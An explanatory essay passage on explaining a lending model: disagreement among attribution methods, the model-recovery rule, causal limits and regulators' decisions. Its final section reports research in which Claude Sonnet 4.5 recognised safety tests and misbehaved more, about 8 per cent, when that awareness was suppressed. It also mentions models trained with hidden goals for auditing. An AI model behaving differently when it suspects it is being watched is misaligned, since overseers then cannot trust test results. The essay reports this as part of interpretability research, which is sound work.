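| What would change this applicant's result? | A line fitted around her | Changes she could make | The model approves her after the suggested change | What matters most for other applicants |
| What drives decisions across all applicants? | A line or short decision tree fitted to everyone | A representative sample of applicants | It matches the model's decisions on new applicants | What one applicant should do |
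| Which applicants does the model treat alike? | Clusters of the model's responses | The same sample, with extra cases from small groups | The groups predict responses for new applicants | That there are natural types of borrower |
| Does the model compute a debt ratio? | An algorithm with the ratio as a step | Pairs of applicants with different incomes and ratios | Interventions inside the network, with controls | That the ratio is a good guide to risk |
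| What causes default? | A causal model of repayment | Borrowers, and people the bank would refuse | It predicts what happens when someone changes debts or loan terms | How the lending model works |

### One applicant and all applicants

An applicant earns £40,000, owes £20,000 and has never missed a payment. Her score is 50, so the bank refuses her. Räz makes her question precise by asking which inputs close to hers would have led the bank to accept her.

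On the tangent at her position, each £1,000 less debt adds 2.5 points and each £1,000 more income adds 1.25. To gain 10 points, she would need £4,000 less debt or £8,000 more income. Running the model again confirms the debt figure, but an income of £48,000 gives a score of only 58.3, and she would need £50,000. The score rises more slowly as income grows, so the bank has to check the tangent's figures against the model before passing them on.

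Now suppose that the bank's applicants fall into six equally large groups, and nobody has missed a payment. Their scores are:

| | Debt of £16,000 | Debt of £20,000 | Debt of £24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of £40,000 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Income of £80,000 | 80 | 75 | 70 |

Income accounts for 79 per cent of the variance in these scores and debt for 19 per cent. The bank approves everyone with the higher income but only a third of those with the lower one. It approves everyone with the smallest debt and half of the rest. Income therefore matters more across all applicants, but for the applicant who was refused, £1,000 of debt matters more than £1,000 of income. Both rankings are right because incomes differ by £40,000 and debts by at most £8,000, so income has the larger total effect despite its smaller effect per pound.

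The best straight line through all six groups has an R-squared of 0.98, but it overstates how much she needs to repay. It takes 1.875 points off for each £1,000 of debt, which implies that she has to repay about £5,300. Repaying £4,000 would be enough, because the bank accepts people who earn £40,000 and owe £16,000. The line gives that group a score of 57.5 and so wrongly predicts that the bank will refuse them.

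### When explanation methods disagree

Data scientists often meet conflicting rankings like these. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. 22 of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

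Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The last column applies them to the two rankings of debt and income above:

| Measure | What it records | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists have in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists have with the same sign | 1 |
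| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 to 1 | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 0 |

The two rankings get the worst possible value on four measures, even though neither is wrong. A low value is therefore a reason to check what each method measures before rejecting either.

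The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP, gradients and integrated gradients, on data about defendants, loans, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but with only seven features in the data, any two top-five lists must share at least three. The methods disagreed more on German loan data, which have 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

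The size of the features also affected how closely the methods agreed. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of a photograph. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers each saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions and said which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that included it, and the product of gradient and input in only 7 per cent. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third or so concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because people often run these methods to find out whether a model is doing something they didn't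 expect.

The paper reports that 86 per cent of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to settle disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem at work, of whom seven had personal rules and five had no answer. The other two suggested measuring something such as fidelity.

### One formula behind eight methods

Han and colleagues explain much of this disagreement by showing that eight popular methods all follow the general recipe for building a proxy, with a linear family *G* and no penalty for complexity:

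$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here *x*₀ is the input to explain, ξ is a random change to it, and *Z* determines which changes are likely. The methods differ in *Z* and in the mismatch measure ℓ:

| Method | Changes to the input | What the line has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random additions | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random additions | Slopes |
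| C-LIME, a version of LIME | Larger random additions | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Shrinking all features together towards zero | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Shrinking them together very slightly | Slopes |
| LIME | Deleting features, with more weight on small deletions | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Deleting features, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Singling out one feature at a time | Outputs |

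No method can be best for every kind of change, because the right slope depends on the neighbourhood, as it did for the rippling line discussed earlier.

Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by a rule called model recovery. If the target model is simple enough to belong to *G*, a method should return that model exactly for some choice of *Z* within the method's type of random change. Suppose a linear model computes income minus twice the debt, and an applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 10. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's weights, 1 and −2. The other five return each weight multiplied by the applicant's value, 40 and −20, so income ranks above debt instead of below it. They do this because the inputs to their linear proxies measure how much of each feature is present, from none to all, instead of the amount in pounds.

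This matches what Krishna and colleagues found on COMPAS. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with gradient × input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

Under the rule, people should use methods that add random amounts to the input for continuous features, such as income and debt. Methods that multiply by the input also qualify if the user changes the mismatch measure so that the line works in pounds. For features that are only present or absent, such as words, the rule favours LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion. None of the eight methods satisfies the rule for features that take several separate values, such as the number of missed payments, so the user would have to design a new one.

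Deleting a continuous feature can miss its effect completely. If a model's output follows sin(*x*) and the applicant's value is π, the output is zero both at her value and after deletion sets *x* to 0. LIME would give the feature no weight even though the output varies between those two points.

The rule is a sensible minimum, but a method that fails it can still be right for a different question. The numbers 40 and −20, for example, correctly describe how much each feature adds compared with a value of zero. Even with a method that passes, the user still has to choose the size of the changes. For the refused applicant, changes of a few thousand pounds would make sense, because she might manage those.

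Measuring fidelity also requires this choice. Han and colleagues took a network that predicted countries' life expectancy and changed the features each method rated least important. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients did best when the researchers set those features to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when the researchers added noise. A bank that compares methods by setting features to zero will therefore tend to favour methods fitted that way, even if its applicants want to know about small changes.

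*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, with developers controlling the amount of disagreement. This could save them from choosing between explanations. But methods that measure different things should disagree when the true answers differ, so agreement alone is not evidence that an explanation is right.

### Groups of applicants and steps inside the model

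To find out which applicants the model treats alike, the bank should cluster the model's responses instead of the applicants' raw data. The model gives a score of 50 both to someone who earns £40,000 and owes £20,000 and to someone with twice the income and twice the debt, but clustering by income and debt would probably separate them.

Suppose the bank wants to offer help with repaying debt, a practical aim of the kind Hennig calls constructive. Repaying £4,000 adds 10 points for everyone in the lower-income groups and 5 for everyone in the higher-income groups, so two clusters, one for lower incomes and one for higher, describe the effect of the repayment exactly. They are much less useful for predicting decisions, because the lower-income cluster contains both people the bank approves and people it refuses.

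No amount of work on outputs will show whether the network computes a debt ratio. It could divide debt by income, as the formula suggests. Or it could subtract debt from income and divide what is left by income:

$$1 - \frac{\text{debt}}{\text{income}} = \frac{\text{income} - \text{debt}}{\text{income}}$$

Both procedures give every applicant the same score, so the bank needs an intervention inside the network. Take a base applicant who earns £80,000, owes £24,000 and has missed one payment, and a source applicant who earns £40,000, owes £16,000 and has missed none. Each scores 60. Researchers then copy the supposed intermediate value from the source's run into the base's run:

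| Value they copy | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| The debt ratio, 0.4 | 100 − 40 − 10 = 50 |
| The income left after debt, 24 | 100 × 24/80 − 10 = 20 |
| The finished score, 60 | 60 |

The missed payment is useful because it separates the ratio from the finished score. If the result is 50 for this pair and the predictions also hold for many other pairs, the network probably has a ratio step. The mapping between activations and the ratio must be too simple to do the division itself, and random networks should fail the same test.

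Räz argues that such information may be useful even to applicants who want only the output explained, because the best explanation may draw on how the model works. An applicant who knows about the ratio, for instance, can see that a higher income will help her less if she takes on more debt at the same time.

### What causes default

A bank could answer every question so far without learning why people default. Suppose only job security affects whether people default. Of every 100 applicants with a debt ratio above 0.4, 60 have insecure jobs, compared with 20 of every 100 with a lower ratio. If 30 per cent of people with insecure jobs default and 5 per cent of the others do, then 20 per cent of applicants above the cut-off will default, compared with 10 per cent of those below it. The ratio is therefore a useful predictor, and a faithful proxy for the lending model will correctly give it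 a large weight, even though paying off an applicant's debt would not change her risk of default.

The bank's own records also don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the bank can't check what happens above its cut-off unless it lends to some of them.

Even for predicting defaults, a proxy's fidelity to the lending model is the wrong thing to measure. Eshbaugh makes this point with the linearity score, which is the R-squared between a network's outputs and those of its best straight-line surrogate. The lending model's score over the six groups is 0.98, and it would be the same whether the bank's predictions of default were excellent or worthless, because the calculation doesn't use actual defaults.

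A linearity score near zero is not a sign of a bad model either. Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve *x* sin(*x*) between −4 and 4, with a little noise. The network predicted the data with an R-squared of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01. The curve is symmetrical about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat.

The paper mentions several cases in which surrogates closely matched a network but predicted the data worse than plain linear models did. Its tables contain only one such case, the doubtful one of medical insurance charges described earlier.

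The test on California house prices is more informative, and it also covered the tenth of the data with the lowest incomes. In that tenth, the linearity score fell from about 0.65 to 0.29, while the network's typical error barely rose, from 0.52 to 0.55. In the top tenth, fidelity held steady but the network's error rose to 0.93. Someone who used low fidelity as a warning sign would have worried about the lowest-income tenth, although the network's error rose far more in the highest-income tenth.

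If the bank wants a readable prediction of default, it should fit a simple model to the repayment records themselves. To learn what causes default, it would also need an experiment, such as offering debt relief to a random half of eligible borrowers, or strong reasons to think it has measured everything else that matters.

### Making a decision from an explanation

A regulator deciding whether banks may use the lending model can't study every applicant, and may have to rely on an explanation of the model. Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025), in *Explaining Models*, ask when her decision will be as good as if she understood the model itself. They assume that she can understand only simple models, such as lines, and that a fixed method turns the true model into a simple one. The method must leave a model unchanged if it is already simple, much as in Han and colleagues' rule. Its explanation of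 a mixture of two models must also be the same mixture of their explanations. Least squares meets both conditions, and Yang and colleagues say SHAP does too.

Let *f*(*x*) now be the net benefit of allowing the lending model for an applicant *x*. If the regulator cares only about the average benefit, a least-squares line *g* is as good as the true model, because its errors cancel out:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[f(x) - g(x)] = 0$$

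The same cancellation occurs in the scores of the six groups. The line's errors are 2.5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, 0 and 2.5, which sum to zero, so the line and the model both average 62.5. The result also requires that inputs and outputs affect the regulator's payoff separately.

This result has limited use, because if only the average matters, someone could tell the regulator the average and the line's slopes would add nothing. The result also applies only when one decision is made for everybody. A bank that decides case by case needs the right answer for each applicant, and the line gets one group in six wrong.

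If the regulator instead cares about the worst case, and the true model could be any bounded function, no explanation of this kind helps. Changing the model's output for one exact combination of income and debt doesn't change a regression over a continuous range, so the regression doesn't limit how much that applicant could be harmed. A more detailed explanation has the same problem, since a finite number of coefficients can't determine the outputs for infinitely many inputs.

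The good result for averages also depends on using exactly the right mix of applicants. Suppose applicants are split equally between two groups, but the sample contains 51 per cent from the first and 49 per cent from the second. If each person in the first group gains £49 and each person in the second loses £51, the sample average is zero, but the true average is a loss of £1. Multiplying both amounts by 1,000 raises the true loss to £1,000 and leaves the sample average at zero. Yang and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, even a tiny mismatch can make the explanation useless in this way.

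One solution is to rule out some models in advance. For example, if the regulator knows that the score never falls when income rises, then anyone who earns more than £40,000 scores at least as high as someone who earns £40,000 and has otherwise the same details. This resembles the earlier finding that explanations become informative when someone can vouch that the model is simple.

Yang and colleagues also suggest giving the regulator a recommendation instead of an explanation. This works in theory because she only needs to know which action is best. But whoever makes the recommendation must know what she values and still has to find the worst case in the true model, which may be the hardest part.

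### A proxy for a task or the full mechanism

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks disagree about how much they need to understand. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the AI company's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks and now looks for whatever works on a concrete problem. The team measures progress with "proxy tasks", which are tasks that researchers can test today and that stand in for a longer-term goal. (The proxy here is the task, whatever kind of model or method the researchers use on it.)

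Its main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind concludes that a very incomplete understanding was enough to be useful.

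The team criticises its own earlier work on similar grounds. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, often trying to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features. The team couldn't tell from better scores what an autoencoder was good for. It learned more from practical tests. Autoencoders mostly failed to make probes more reliable on unfamiliar data, but they did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for.

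In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the more ambitious aim of fully understanding how networks work. He argues that the field has made plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. According to Barez and colleagues, supporters of this aim also argue that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures. They propose starting with loose tests of features and circuits and making the tests stricter as methods improve.

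In the Sonnet example, the 8 per cent could be the model's rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test, or the intervention itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind acknowledges that such side effects are a core difficulty. A fuller account of the mechanism would help to tell the two explanations apart.

Google DeepMind replies that full understanding seems far out of reach, partly because the errors of sparse autoencoders show no sign of disappearing. It thinks ambitious work can continue but should also have to show results on practical tasks. That standard could undervalue basic research, since nobody could have listed the uses of Newton's mechanics before he worked it out. Practical tasks can also mislead. In Google DeepMind's example, a lie detector passes its test by catching only explicit admissions of lying. But a proxy task can also test understanding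 directly, as when researchers train a hidden goal into a model and ask other teams to find it.

Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic approach for immediate safety measures and the ambitious one for guaranteeing that harmful behaviour is absent. They add that ambitious methods have so far succeeded mainly on small models in controlled settings. For the lending model, a pragmatic proxy would be enough to remove most of the influence of an applicant's postcode, if the bank could confirm afterwards that decisions no longer changed with the postcode. The bank would need something close to the full mechanism to promise that no applicant will trigger a hidden rule. At present, it would have a better chance of keeping that promise with a model built so that the score can never fall when debt falls.
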